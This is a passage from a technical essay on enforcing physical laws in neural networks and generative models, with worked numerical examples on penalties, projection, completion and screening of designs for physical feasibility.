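The solution is x = 1.091 for λ = 10 and x = 1.010 for λ = 100. It exceeds the limit for every finite λ, because the squared penalty has zero slope at x = 1, where increasing x still improves the objective.

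A very large λ makes the violation negligible but slows the search. The penalty is then so steep that gradient descent is stable only with a step size below 1/(1 + λ). If the objective also includes a term (y − 2)², where y is unconstrained, each step reduces the distance from y to 2 by at most a fraction 2/(1 + λ). Reducing that distance to a hundredth of its initial value takes about 230 steps for λ = 100 and about 23,000 for λ = 10,000.

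The unsquared penalty λ max(0, x − 1) puts the solution exactly at the limit, x = 1, when λ is at least 2, the rate at which the objective improves there. However, the penalty's slope changes abruptly at that point, which can make a gradient search jump back and forth across the limit.

Engineers usually average the penalty over the training cases when they train a network, so small violations can remain in many cases. Li, Tuor and colleagues (2025), in *Homotopy-Guided Self-Supervised Learning of Parametric Solutions for AC Optimal Power Flow*, trained a network for a 30-bus grid with penalty weights of 100,000 on power balance and 1,000,000 on operating limits. In 100 test cases, the largest power imbalance still averaged 0.013 units, or 1.3 MW if one unit is 100 MW.

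They more than halved this, to 0.006, by changing the problem gradually during training. At first the lines had almost no impedance, which makes a feasible state easy to find, and later stages restored their real impedance. Gradual tightening was less reliable on a general test problem with 100 variables. One schedule cut the average worst violation from 0.125 to 0.018 but raised the objective, which was being minimised, from 209 to 272. Another raised both, to 0.199 and 447.

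### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, applies penalties to a differential equation. The network takes a position and a time and outputs the physical quantity there, such as the velocity u. For Burgers' equation, training minimises

average of (∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x)² over sample points + w × (average squared error at the start and the boundaries)

Software computes the derivatives directly from the network's formula, so the method needs neither a mesh nor solved examples. Rowan, Maute and Doostan (2025), in *Physics-informed solution reconstruction in elasticity and heat transfer*, trace the idea back more than two decades. They describe adding measurements as another penalty so that training can also estimate unknown properties, such as a fluid's viscosity.

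A small loss does not guarantee a correct solution. Consider the equation du/dt = −u with u = 1 at t = 0, whose solution is about 0.37 at t = 1. Suppose training enforces the equation only at t = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. A function that drops from 1 to 0 before t = 0.1 and then stays at 0 has the right starting value and a residual of zero at every checked point. Its loss is zero, but its value at t = 1 is 0 instead of 0.37. Adding points forces the false drop to be steeper, which is harder for a network to represent, but no finite number of points rules it out. The standing jump in Burgers' equation, which the entropy condition rejects, goes undetected in the same way.

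The terms of the loss can also compete. Every constant velocity satisfies Burgers' equation exactly, so if the residual term dominates, training may settle near a constant velocity and then improve the fit to the starting values only slowly. A larger w corrects this but gives the equation less weight. *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching* (Utkarsh, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which adding more constraints to a PINN made its solution worse because the loss terms competed.

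### Multipliers and worst-case bounds

Multiplier methods remove much of the guesswork from choosing weights. In the example with a limit of 1, the method adds a term μ(x − 1) and minimises

(x − 2)² + μ(x − 1) + λ(x − 1)²

After each minimisation, the method increases μ by 2λ(x − 1), so the penalty for a given violation grows as long as the violation persists. Starting from μ = 0 with λ = 10, the successive answers are 1.0909, 1.0083 and 1.0008. The excess over 1 shrinks by a factor of 11 each time while λ stays fixed, and μ approaches 2, the same rate that the unsquared penalty needed.

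In *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this idea to train a network. They update the network for a while, then raise each constraint's multiplier in proportion to its total violation over the training set. This finds suitable multipliers for the training cases but gives no guarantee for a new case.

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) obtains a guarantee by computing bounds that hold for every input in a given range. Suppose one unit of a network computes max(0, 2a − b), where a and b both lie between 0 and 1. Then 2a − b lies between −1 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2. Repeating this calculation through all the layers bounds the final output and therefore the largest possible violation. These bounds can be loose. If a and b are always equal, for example,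 the unit's true maximum is 1.

Giraud and colleagues add these worst-case bounds to the training penalties and verify the trained neural network. They report the first complete verification of all operating limits for learned AC dispatch on large grids, with up to 793 buses. A verified bound may still allow a violation, but only up to a known size. One of their two kinds of neural network also leaves small power imbalances at the buses. They accept a total imbalance of up to 1% and also report the average error per bus, because surpluses and deficits can cancel in the total.

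### Outputs that cannot break the law

Some laws need no penalty because an engineer can choose a form of output that always satisfies them. If a concentration must be positive, the network can output any number z and the program can use exp(z), which is positive for every z. If an inflow of 10 splits between two pipes, the network can output z₁ and z₂, and the first pipe receives the share

exp(z₁)/(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂))

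With z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, the outflows are 7.31 and 2.69. The two outflows always add up to 10, whatever the network outputs. The matrix inequality for inertia allows a similar construction.

To keep a voltage between 0.95 and 1.05, the program can compute it as 1 + 0.05 tanh(z), where tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The voltage then approaches its limits but never reaches them, although optimal solutions often lie exactly at a limit. At z = 3 the voltage is 1.0498 and the slope is only about 1% of its value at z = 0, so training changes the output very slowly. Cutting off values beyond the limits lets the output reach them, but the slope is zero wherever a value is cut off.

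Entire equations of motion can have a law built in. In a Hamiltonian neural network, which Samuel Greydanus and colleagues proposed in 2019, the network outputs an energy H that depends on position q and momentum p, and the motion follows from

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The energy then changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0, so the model conserves its learned H exactly, even if H differs from the real energy. It also cannot describe friction, so a weight on a spring oscillates forever in the model instead of eventually coming to rest. A computer must still advance the motion in time steps, and the explicit Euler method would add false energy here too.

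For a two-dimensional flow of water, a network can output a single function ψ and set the velocities along x and y to ∂ψ/∂y and −∂ψ/∂x. At every point, any net outflow along one axis then equals the net inflow along the other, so no water appears or disappears. For a molecule, a network can compute the energy from the distances between atoms alone, so rotating the molecule leaves the energy unchanged. But a molecule and its mirror image have the same distances, so a generator that outputs only distances cannot control the handedness of its molecules.

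A design can be unusable even when each of its parts has a valid form. *Co-PILOT* (2026) searches for the internal structure of magnesium alloys with a network that outputs an image, and a rule converts each pixel's colour into a valid crystal orientation. The simulator can still fail on some of these images, so the method trains a classifier on failed attempts and uses it to steer the search away from such images. It also separately penalises unphysical numbers of crystal grains.

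### Completion

When a law is an equation, the network can predict some of the variables and a solver can calculate the rest. If it predicts 6 for the first pipe, the inflow of 10 leaves 4 for the second. Donti, Rolnick and Kolter introduced a general version in *DC3* (2021), short for deep constraint completion and correction. *SOMTP* (2024), a study of robot trajectory planning, sets out its steps:

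1. The network outputs some of the variables, p.
2. A solver finds the remaining variables, φ(p), that satisfy the equations.
3. A correction moves p in the direction that reduces the squared violation of the limits.
4. The remaining variables move along with p, according to the slope of φ.

Suppose the second pipe can carry at most 3.5. The squared violation is (4 − 3.5)² = 0.25, and a gradient step with γ = 0.25 changes the outflows from 6 and 4 to 6.25 and 3.75. Each step halves the excess, leaving about 0.016 after five steps. The total stays at 10, but a fixed number of steps may not bring the flow within the limit, so training still includes penalties. In its tests of DC3, *Diffusion-based learning framework for Constrained Nonconvex Optimization with Weighted Bootstrapped Refinement* (2025) used a penalty weight of 5 for both equations and limits.

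Nonlinear equations are harder to enforce. The hand of a rigid arm 1 m long must satisfy x² + y² = 1. If the network predicts x = 0.6, the solver must choose between y = 0.8 and y = −0.8. If it predicts x = 1.2, no solution exists. Corrections can also break the equation. If one moves x from 0.6 to 0.7 and adjusts y from 0.8 using the slope at the old point, the hand ends up at (0.7, 0.725), where x² + y² is about 1.016. For this reason, *T-SKM-Net* (2025) says that DC3 cannot strictly guarantee that its equations hold. Solving for y again would restore the equation but require more computation.

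Completion can also magnify errors. If the correct position is (0.995, 0.100) and the network predicts x = 0.980, the solver returns y = 0.199. An error of 0.015 in x becomes an error of about 0.1 in y, even though the completed point satisfies the equation exactly.

The learned AC dispatch described earlier also relies on completion, since a power-flow calculation supplies the rest of the state. Training through this calculation requires working out how the solution changes when the prediction changes. Zhang and colleagues reduce the work by differentiating only the last few steps of the solver. A one-variable example shows why this can be enough. Suppose the solver repeats z_new = 0.1z + x until z stops changing, at z = x/0.9. The exact slope of the solution with respect to x is about 1.11. Differentiating only the last step gives a slope of 1, which is 10% too small but has the right sign.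 Differentiating the last two steps gives 1.1.

Their solver uses some of the DC model's assumptions, but only to choose the next step. It measures the remaining imbalance with the full AC equations, so a converged result satisfies those equations. On grids with 57 to 189 buses, they report near-zero violations and costs less than 3% above those of a conventional solver. The operating limits remain soft because training enforces them through multipliers.

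An untrained network may propose settings for which the power-flow calculation finds no solution, which stops training. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, reduce this risk by training the network to predict a correction to the DC dispatch. During training, an optimiser looks for a nearby low-cost state that satisfies the AC equations and limits, and the network learns to bring its predictions closer to that state. Once trained, the network can work with an ordinary power-flow calculation, which does not enforce the limits, so some violations remain. In tests on grids with 118 and 9,241 buses, they report a 40-fold speedup, average violations of about 10⁻⁴ and costs within 1% of the optimum.

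### Projection

Projection lets the network predict every variable and then moves the prediction to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. For linear equations Ay = b and a prediction ŷ, the nearest point is

y = ŷ − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Aŷ − b)

Suppose the network predicts outflows of 6 and 3 for an inflow of 10. Here A is the row (1, 1), Aŷ − b is −1 and AAᵀ is 2, so the formula adds ½ to each outflow and gives 6.5 and 3.5.

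If the true outflows are 7 and 3, the sum of squared errors falls from 1 to 0.5, although the second value was correct before the projection and is now wrong. The improvement in the total is no accident. When the truth satisfies the linear equations, the prediction, its projection and the truth form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras

(error before)² = (error after)² + (size of the correction)²

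If the pipe leaks 1 unit, the true outflows may be 6 and 3. In that case the prediction was correct, and the projection adds a squared error of 0.5.

The plain formula treats all outputs as equally reliable. If the error variance of the first outflow is known to be nine times that of the second, a weighted projection applies nine-tenths of the correction to the first outflow, giving 6.9 and 3.1. This is closer to 7 and 3, but choosing the weights requires evidence about the errors.

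Limits and equations have to be enforced together. Suppose a model predicts 10.5 and −0.3 for two quantities that must be non-negative and add up to 10. The formula changes these to 10.4 and −0.4, which have the right total but still include a negative value. Setting that value to zero afterwards raises the total to 10.4. The nearest point that satisfies both conditions is 10 and 0. Finding such points in larger problems generally requires solving a small optimisation problem.

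Faster methods exist for particular constraints. According to *DiffSlack* (2026), LOOP-LC maps outputs directly into a set defined by linear constraints but needs a known interior point, and HardNet has a direct formula for linear constraints that change with the input. *CAffNet* (2026) extends this type of projection to any number of constraints, including redundant ones. Redundancy matters because writing the same flow balance twice makes every entry of AAᵀ equal to 2, and that matrix has no inverse.

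For a nonlinear constraint, a program can replace the equation with its straight-line approximation, project the network's output onto that approximation, and repeat. If the network puts the hand of the 1 m arm at (0.9, 0.9), then x² + y² exceeds the required value of 1 by 0.62. One step moves the hand to (0.728, 0.728) and reduces the excess to 0.059, and a second step reduces it to less than 0.001. At (0, 0), x² + y² has zero slope, so the method cannot determine which way to move the hand. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) use repeated corrections of this kind for equations and limits, and prove that the corrections reach any chosen tolerance under certain regularity conditions.

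They also keep the correction active during training, so the network learns how the correction will change its outputs. The correction can still hinder learning. If an arm can reach only the square with |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, the correction moves every prediction with both x and y above 1 to the corner (1, 1). Small changes to such a prediction don't change the result, so training receives no signal. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers understand little about how close such networks come to the true optimum when the correction changes their outputs greatly.

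### Physics in generative models

Because a generative model works in many steps, engineers can introduce a law during training, at each step or at the end.

A physics penalty during training can conflict with the model's main task. Midway through generation, the correct estimate is still an average, such as the bond length of 0.71 instead of 1 in the earlier example, and a penalty would push the network away from that estimate. Baldan, Guardone and Liu (2025), in *Physics vs Distributions*, address this by continuing the generation further before measuring the violation.

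They also combine the two training objectives so that neither update works against the other. Suppose the step (3, 0) would improve the fit to the data and (−0.6, 0.8) would improve the physics. Their sum, (2.4, 0.8), makes the physics worse. Scaling both steps to length 1 before adding them gives (0.4, 0.8), which improves both the fit and the physics. This method doesn't increase the time needed to generate an output, but the law remains a soft constraint.

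Guidance works with an already trained model. At each step, the program measures the violation and adjusts the unfinished output to reduce it. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* points out that the result depends strongly on the weight given to this adjustment, and that too large a step can move the output away from anything the model has learned. The gains can also be modest. In tests on fluid flow, *Self-Augmented Diffusion Guidance for Physics-Informed Generation* (2026) compared generated flows with numerical solutions from the same starting states. Applying its guidance twice instead of once reduced the average deviation only from 0.0119 to 0.0111. The best results came from combining guidance with physics penalties in training and a separate correction.

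Utkarsh and colleagues correct the output during generation with a method called PCFM. Their model starts from a noisy field, and its network gives the rate at which to change that field as τ runs from 0 to 1. At each step, PCFM does the following:

1. It follows the network's current direction to τ = 1 to predict the final field.
2. It projects this field towards the constraint, using a straight-line approximation.
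3. It mixes the corrected field with the original noise in the proportions for the next value of τ. At τ = 0.3, the mixture is 70% noise and 30% field.
4. If necessary, it adjusts the mixture to reduce the violation expected at the end.

A final projection enforces the constraint fully. Because most corrections come early, the network can adapt the rest of the field to them.

In one test, Utkarsh and colleagues specified the starting state of a flow that obeys Burgers' equation. PCFM satisfied both this condition and the conservation of mass, and the squared error of its average field was 0.0005, compared with 0.137 for the unconstrained model. Much of this gain probably came from the starting state, which the unconstrained model was not given. An earlier correction method, ECI, also matched the starting state exactly, but in doing so it raised the error in mass conservation to about 30 times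 that of the unconstrained model.

### When the constraint holds but the flow is wrong

In *Manifold Attracting Flow Matching*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly test whether outputs that satisfy a constraint exactly are also realistic. They generated Burgers flows with a prescribed average velocity, which corresponds to mass in this equation, and chemical reactions with a prescribed total amount of two substances. To measure realism, they ran a conventional solver from the first frame of each generated sequence and compared its later frames with the generated ones. The difference is listed in the table as the rollout error.

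| Method | Burgers: mass error | Burgers: rollout error | Reaction: rollout error | Reaction: negative concentrations per million values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.36 | 1.13% | 1.31% | 4 |
| Projection at the end | below 10⁻⁷ | 27.0% | 10.4% | 88 |
| PCFM | below 10⁻⁷ | 7.61% | 3.03% | 1,790 |
| Guidance using the network's gradient | 0.026 | 17.2% | 1.56% | 5 |
| Their own method | below 10⁻⁷ | 0.965% | 2.74% | 233 |

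For Burgers' equation, projection at the end made the mass almost exactly right but the motion far less realistic. The projection adds the same number c to every velocity in a frame. Under this equation, a flow that is faster by c everywhere must also carry its pattern along faster by c, but the projection leaves the pattern where it was, so the corrected velocities no longer match the movement from frame to frame.

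In the reaction test, PCFM conserved the total amount but produced about 400 times as many negative concentrations as the uncorrected model. The total can be correct even if one concentration is below zero, as long as another is too high.

Chen and colleagues' method keeps a running candidate for the final answer. At each step, it splits the change suggested by the network into a part that doesn't affect the constraint violation and a part that does. It follows the first part gradually and replaces the second with a steady reduction of the violation. For example, suppose the candidate outflows are 6 and 3, the required total is 10, and the network suggests 8 and 3. The suggested change is (2, 0) = (1, −1) + (1, 1), and only (1, 1) affects the total. Following half of (1, −1) and removing half of the missing flow gives 6.75 and 2.75, with a total of 9.5.

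Replacing the remembered part of the candidate with the latest prediction at every step raised the rollout error on Burgers' equation from 0.965% to 7.68%. The mass error hardly changed, so checking the mass constraint would not have revealed this increase.

Projection does not always do damage. In another test, where the constraint fixed the kinetic energy of a swirling flow, projection at the end slightly reduced the rollout error, from 3.68% to 3.62%. The energy was wrong by only about 1.9% before the correction, and since energy grows with the square of velocity, changing the velocities by about 0.9% was enough to correct it.

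The developers of one of the methods made these comparisons, using a single trained network for each problem. In the reaction test, their method's rollout error is twice that of the uncorrected model. Its Burgers flows also vary too little, with an error of 46% in their spread, compared with 23% without correction and 9% with projection at the end.

### How exact constraints can mislead

Many false states can satisfy a constraint exactly. Each Burgers sequence had 65 frames of 512 values, or 33,280 numbers, and the mass condition fixed only 65 combinations of them. A uniform velocity with the right average satisfies Burgers' equation at all times, so a generator that always returned it would score perfectly on both the mass condition and the rollout test while showing none of the variety in real flows.

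Adding more constraints can narrow the choice. Utkarsh and colleagues found that enforcing the equation at a few more points improved their Burgers flows, including the position of the shock. But in a test by Chen and colleagues, more constraints made the outputs worse. Their model generated two fields linked by Poisson's equation, and the constraint fixed the values of one field at separate sensor positions. With projection at the end, the mismatch between the fields rose from 22.7% with 64 sensors to 46.3% with 256. The projection overwrote single values without adjusting their neighbours, so each extra sensor could introduce another mismatch. The conditions added in the Burgers test, by contrast, linked neighbouring values.

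A law can also hold in one regime and fail in another. While a Burgers flow is smooth, the total of u²/2, a form of energy, is conserved. In a shock with u = +1 on the left and −1 on the right, this energy flows in at a rate of ⅓ from each side, but the amount inside does not grow because the shock destroys energy at a rate of ⅔. A network that conserves this energy exactly would be correct only until the shock forms.

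If the assumed law conflicts with measurements, exact enforcement can hide the conflict. Suppose both ends of a rod are at temperature 0 and a thermometer in the middle reads 1. An engineer assumes that no heat enters along the rod, so the temperature u should be 0 everywhere. A program that has to match the reading must add heat that the assumed law leaves out, and the numerical method determines where it goes. Minimising ∫(u″)² dx, the squared residual, spreads the heat along the rod and gives a temperature of 0.69 a quarter of the way along. Minimising ∫(u′)² dx puts all the heat at the thermometer and gives 0.50 at the same point. If heat enters evenly along the rod, the correct value is 0.75.

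Rowan and colleagues call such additions constraint forces and show that they can strongly affect the computed state. They recommend choosing the form of the added source explicitly and making it as small as possible. Its size then indicates how badly the assumed law fits the data.

Exact constraints are still useful where small errors accumulate, as in a learned simulator that gains a little mass at every step. Enforcing mass balance removes this drift, but does not ensure that the mass is in the right place.

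### Choosing a method

| Method | Guarantee for new cases | Effect on accuracy | Extra work for each output | Suitable constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties and multipliers | None without separate verification | May trade accuracy for smaller violations | None | Almost any with a computable violation |
| Outputs built to obey the law | Exact for the chosen law | Cannot represent cases where the law fails | Very little | Signs, sums, ranges, some conservation laws and symmetries |
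| Completion | Equations hold to the solver's precision, limits may not | Can magnify errors in the predicted variables | Solving the equations | Equations that determine the remaining variables |
| Linear projection | Exact up to rounding | Cannot increase total squared error if the truth satisfies the constraints | A matrix formula or a small optimisation | Linear equations and limits |
| Repeated nonlinear projection | Holds to a tolerance if the steps converge | Can help or harm | Several linear calculations | Smooth equations and limits |
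| Correction during generation | Holds to a tolerance after a successful final projection | Ranges from improvement to serious distortion | A correction at many steps | Mostly equations so far |

Some constraints add more time than others. In the Poisson test, Chen and colleagues generated 512 pairs of fields in 6.6 seconds without constraints, 15.8 seconds with a version of PCFM and 17.9 seconds with their own method. In the reaction test, PCFM and their method took almost the same time, about 0.04 seconds per output, while guidance that uses the network's gradient took twice as long.

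Adding a correction to a finished model is convenient but can make its predictions less accurate. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* notes that the Gauss-Seidel projection, which gave perfectly valid molecules in its developers' tests, requires the model to be trained further. The predicted structures are less accurate if the projection is applied only during generation.

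Engineers often combine methods. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use completion for the power equations and multipliers for the limits. But when an equation is enforced exactly, its residual can no longer be used to detect errors. In the study of patterned metal sheets, a large residual of a physical equation indicated that the surrogate was probably wrong. After projection onto that equation, the residual is always zero, even far outside the surrogate's validity domain. Engineers can keep the information by recording the size of the correction. If a network's outflows usually need a correction of 0.1 and one case needs 3, either the prediction or the assumed balance is worth checking.

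## Testing whether a result is physically possible

A large correction is a reason to recheck a result, but it does not show whether the result is possible. Without a full description of R, engineers have to test results against the conditions they know. What a test proves depends on whether its condition is necessary, sufficient or both.

### Necessary and sufficient checks

A check is necessary if every realisable candidate passes it, and sufficient if every candidate that passes is realisable. A candidate that fails a necessary check is unrealisable, but one that passes may be unrealisable too, unless the check is also sufficient.

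The thrown ball shows that a result can pass an energy check and still be physically impossible. The ball's energy per kilogram is ½v² + 10h, where v is its speed and h its height. Energy is conserved between release, where this is 50 + 150 = 200, and landing at 20 m/s, where it is 200 + 0 = 200. But the formula for the ball's motion also gives an energy of 200 at t = −1, before the throw, and at t = 4, when it puts the ball 25 m underground at 30 m/s (450 − 250 = 200). Both times pass the energy check, but the bound t ≥ 0 rules out the first and h ≥ 0 rules out the second.

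A failed check is stronger evidence, provided the engineer has counted everything the law covers. A box that slides to a stop loses all its kinetic energy, and a check that left out heat would wrongly reject this motion as impossible. The violation must also be larger than the numerical error. With steps of 0.1 s, the crude simulator of the ball has gained 7.5% in energy by t = 3, but its predicted landing time is only 2.5% too late. A 1% tolerance on energy would reject this prediction even though it is accurate enough for catching the ball.

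The pseudo-inertia condition for a rigid body is, for practical purposes, necessary and sufficient. Most checks in use are only necessary, or approximately necessary, like the loose limits that PoseBusters places on bond lengths. A check can also cover less than its name suggests. *VLM-DEWM* (2026), a planning system for factory robots, has a "Physical Consistency Check" that covers collisions and whether one object fits inside another. It does not cover joint limits or whether a load stays stable when the robot accelerates, which it leaves to the robot's low-level controller.

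According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a predicted image can show a scene with consistent distances in which an object still falls through its support. A robot's forecast can also look accurate while its action comes too late or causes a collision, according to *RoboDyna* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle moving objects.

### An order of tests

It makes sense to run the cheap tests first, since a result that fails one of them needs no prototype.

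| Test | Cost | Errors it can reveal | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units and bounds | Almost nothing | Some wrong formulas, negative masses, efficiencies above 100% | Wrong values within the bounds |
| Conservation laws | A sum over the computed result | Mass, energy or charge that appears or disappears | The right total in the wrong place |
| Finer mesh or time step | Several more simulations | Artefacts that shrink with the cells or steps | Physics missing from the equations |
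| Independent solver | A second program and its set-up | Programming mistakes and numerical errors of one program | Assumptions that both programs share |
| Prototype | Materials, labour and time | Any error large enough to affect the measurements | Behaviour in conditions that nobody tested |

If someone writes the distance that gravity subtracts from the ball's height as 5t instead of 5t², a check of units exposes the mistake, because the 5 is in metres per second squared and 5t is therefore a speed. The check would miss the mistake of writing 10t², which has the correct units. Wide bounds, like the one on drag in the *ShapeBench* diagnostics, can also miss mistakes.

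Refining the time step can also give an estimate of the numerical error, even when the exact solution is unknown. The crude simulator gives a landing time of 3.075 s with steps of 0.1 s and 3.0375 s with steps of 0.05 s. If the error is proportional to the step, halving the step halves the error, so the remaining error is 0.0375 s and the corrected answer is 3.000 s. This estimate does not include the error from leaving air resistance out of the equations. The answers would converge to 3 s even if the ball were a balloon.

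The engineer has to keep the design fixed when testing it on a finer mesh, because rerunning the optimiser on that mesh can produce a finer checkerboard.

An independent solver is most useful as a check when its assumptions differ from those of the original solver. If the original is a DC power-flow program that leaves out line losses, a second DC program would leave them out too, but an AC program would reveal the missing losses.

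Building a prototype shows that an object can exist, but someone has to measure the prototype to test its predicted performance. For example, a workshop could perhaps build the car with the drooping rear, but only a wind tunnel or road test would show whether its drag is as low as predicted.

### What a screen leaves behind

Even a check that catches most impossible designs may not make the best-looking results trustworthy. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 designs, of which 100 are unphysical. A check catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest:

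unphysical designs that pass: 100 − 90 = 10
sound designs that pass: 900 − 45 = 855

Only 10 of the 865 designs that pass, or about 1.2%, are unphysical, but if those 10 have the highest scores, they fill the engineer's top ten. This can easily happen, because a design often gets its high score by breaking a physical limit.

A second check with the same error rates would leave about one of the 10 if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. If both checks missed the same kind of design, all 10 would remain.

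The proportion of passing designs that are unphysical also depends on how common unphysical designs are in the search results. If 900 of 1,000 designs are unphysical, the same check passes 90 of them, along with 95 of the 100 sound designs. Almost half of the designs that pass are then unphysical, although the check's error rates have not changed.

It is therefore better to run a computationally demanding test on the top-ranked designs than on a random sample. If each test takes 90 processor-hours, about as much as a car simulation, testing all 865 designs would take 77,850 processor-hours, while testing the top 20 would take 1,800. If the test is accurate, it would identify the 10 false designs in the top 20 and leave 10 sound ones. A random sample of 20 would contain only 0.2 of the false designs on average.

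### Searching against the check

The figure of 90% describes designs that nobody chose with the check in mind. Suppose an optimiser instead discards each design that fails and tries a variation of it. If every variation is unphysical and has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 passes is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

Variations of one design are not independent in practice, so the true figure may be lower. But a gradient search may do much better than chance, because it can follow the slope of the check towards a pass.

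Once a check for physical possibility is used as a constraint in the optimisation, every result passes it, so passing is no longer independent evidence that the result is possible. The search can also exploit the check's mistakes, as it can with a surrogate's confidence score. An exact check, such as the pseudo-inertia condition, avoids this problem because no physically impossible body satisfies it, however long the optimiser searches. A learned classifier or a set of rules of thumb can accept impossible results, and the optimiser can find them.

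Engineers can keep at least one test out of the search and apply it only to the final designs. The test becomes less useful if they adjust the search after each failure and test again, because they are then gradually optimising against it too. Physical measurements are least affected by this, because a design that consistently does well in accurate measurements has the measured property, at least under the test conditions.

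### Screening robot motions before execution

Some robots use a learned model to propose a sequence of actions and predict the resulting motion. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (2026) proposes screening these proposals before they reach the motors. The paper calls a predicted motion admissible if it is consistent with assumed limits on how the system can move, and the screen tests several conditions necessary for admissibility.

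Each later position must be reachable from the earlier ones in the time available. A measure of the motion's growth over the whole sequence must stay below the largest value that admissible motions can produce. The actions must stay within their usual range, and the motion must agree with what a learned model predicts from them.

A final condition applies to models that predict several steps at once. Predicting two seconds ahead should give the same answer as predicting one second ahead and then another second from there. If the answers differ, the model contains an error. For the ball, the direct formula gives 15 m at t = 2. Predicting from t = 1, when the ball is at rest at 20 m, also gives 20 − 5 = 15 m. Agreement does not rule out an error, however, because a model that wrongly set gravity to 5 m/s² instead of 10 would give 25 m both ways.

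Some added conditions do not make the test stricter. If an object can move at most 2 cm in one step, it cannot move more than 6 cm in three, so a separate 6 cm limit over three steps rules out nothing more. The paper proves that its limits on longer displacements are redundant in this way.

The experiment used recordings of PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target on a table. It compared 700 original sequences of 32 steps with 5,250 altered ones. Some alterations added a smooth bump to the path or delayed the motion relative to the actions. Others changed only the actions.

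The table compares ways of scoring a sequence. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered sequence scores worse than a randomly chosen original one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the score measures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Difference from the learned model's predictions | 0.982 |
| The same difference, scaled by the disagreement among several models | 0.972 |
| The largest of all the violation scores | 0.957 |
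| Disagreement among the models alone | 0.828 |
| Limits on the motion alone | 0.592 |
| Limits on the actions alone | 0.529 |

Checking the motion against limits did little better than guessing. Such checks can't detect a problem when the path is an original recording and only the actions have changed, because the motion itself is unaltered. The most useful test checked whether the actions would produce the motion.

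In a replay test, the program replaced each rejected sequence with an original one. The full screen stopped 87.7% of the altered sequences and wrongly intervened in 8.5% of the originals. Using only the difference from the model's predictions worked better, stopping 89.2% and wrongly intervening in 4.7%. Taking the largest of several scores can add false alarms because any one of them can trigger a rejection. If four independent scores each give a false alarm in 2.5% of cases, at least one does so in 9.6%. The full screen's advantage is that a record of its separate scores can indicate which condition failed.

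About 88% of the sequences in the experiment were altered, but a good robot would propose invalid sequences far less often. If 100 of 10,000 proposals were invalid, a check with the same detection and false-alarm rates would stop 88 of them and interrupt about 840 valid ones, so fewer than one intervention in ten would be justified. That may be acceptable if the robot loses little progress on its task when it falls back, as in the replay.

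According to the paper, passing the screen does not imply safety, task success or a correct prediction. The screen monitored only the pusher's position, so it could not determine whether the pusher had moved through the block. Its limits came from recorded behaviour, so it could reject a motion only because it was new. The alterations were artificial, and no robot carried out the motions. The paper suggests adding conditions on contact, torque and energy where a robot can measure the necessary quantities.

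### Designs that looked impossible and worked

Researchers would have missed some real discoveries if they had rejected every result that departed from experience. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015) introduced Melvin, a program that assembles optical components into experiments and calculates the quantum state each would produce. It stores useful groups of components and reuses them in larger arrangements. In an entangled state, measurements on separate particles are linked. Melvin found ways to create entangled states that physicists had previously known only in theory.

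Dharna and colleagues report that researchers at first dismissed some computer-proposed quantum experiments as impossible and later validated them. In an account they include, Mario Krenn, one of the developers of the search program Melvin, describes a ten-dimensional entangled state that the program found despite a limit he had set. According to *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020), a review by the developers, laboratories have since carried out many of Melvin's designs.

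Melvin's calculations used accepted quantum theory, so its designs were surprising but did not violate physical law. They were also easy to examine because, according to the review, the resulting states usually consist of a few terms with simple fractions as probabilities, which physicists can interpret. An independent calculation could therefore confirm a strange proposal before anyone built it.

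Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes a stranger case, because the design contradicted the model that engineers normally use. He evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit could use 100 logic cells but no clock or outside components. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 millisecond and 0.1 milliseconds respectively, so the circuit had to measure times far longer than its cells' response times. Thompson writes that many people thought this would be impossible.

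The program tested each candidate on the real chip for five seconds. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. Thompson then held cells at constant values, one after another, to find out which mattered. Only 32 did. Some of those had no connection through which they could influence the output, but holding one of them constant severely disrupted the circuit. He suggests that the cells interacted through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

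A digital simulator models unconnected cells as having no influence on each other, so it could not have reproduced this circuit's behaviour. In the order of tests above, the independent solver's result would have wrongly suggested that the circuit was unrealistic, and testing the prototype would then have shown that it worked.

The prototype circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, but made errors when Thompson cooled or heated the chip further. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages to find circuits that work in a wider range of conditions.

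If a design appears to create energy, an error in the calculation is far more likely than a real effect, because the evidence for conservation of energy is overwhelming. A design that contradicts a modelling assumption, such as the independence of unconnected cells, may rely on an effect that the model leaves out. A design that merely looks odd has not failed any physical test, so it makes sense to test it more thoroughly.

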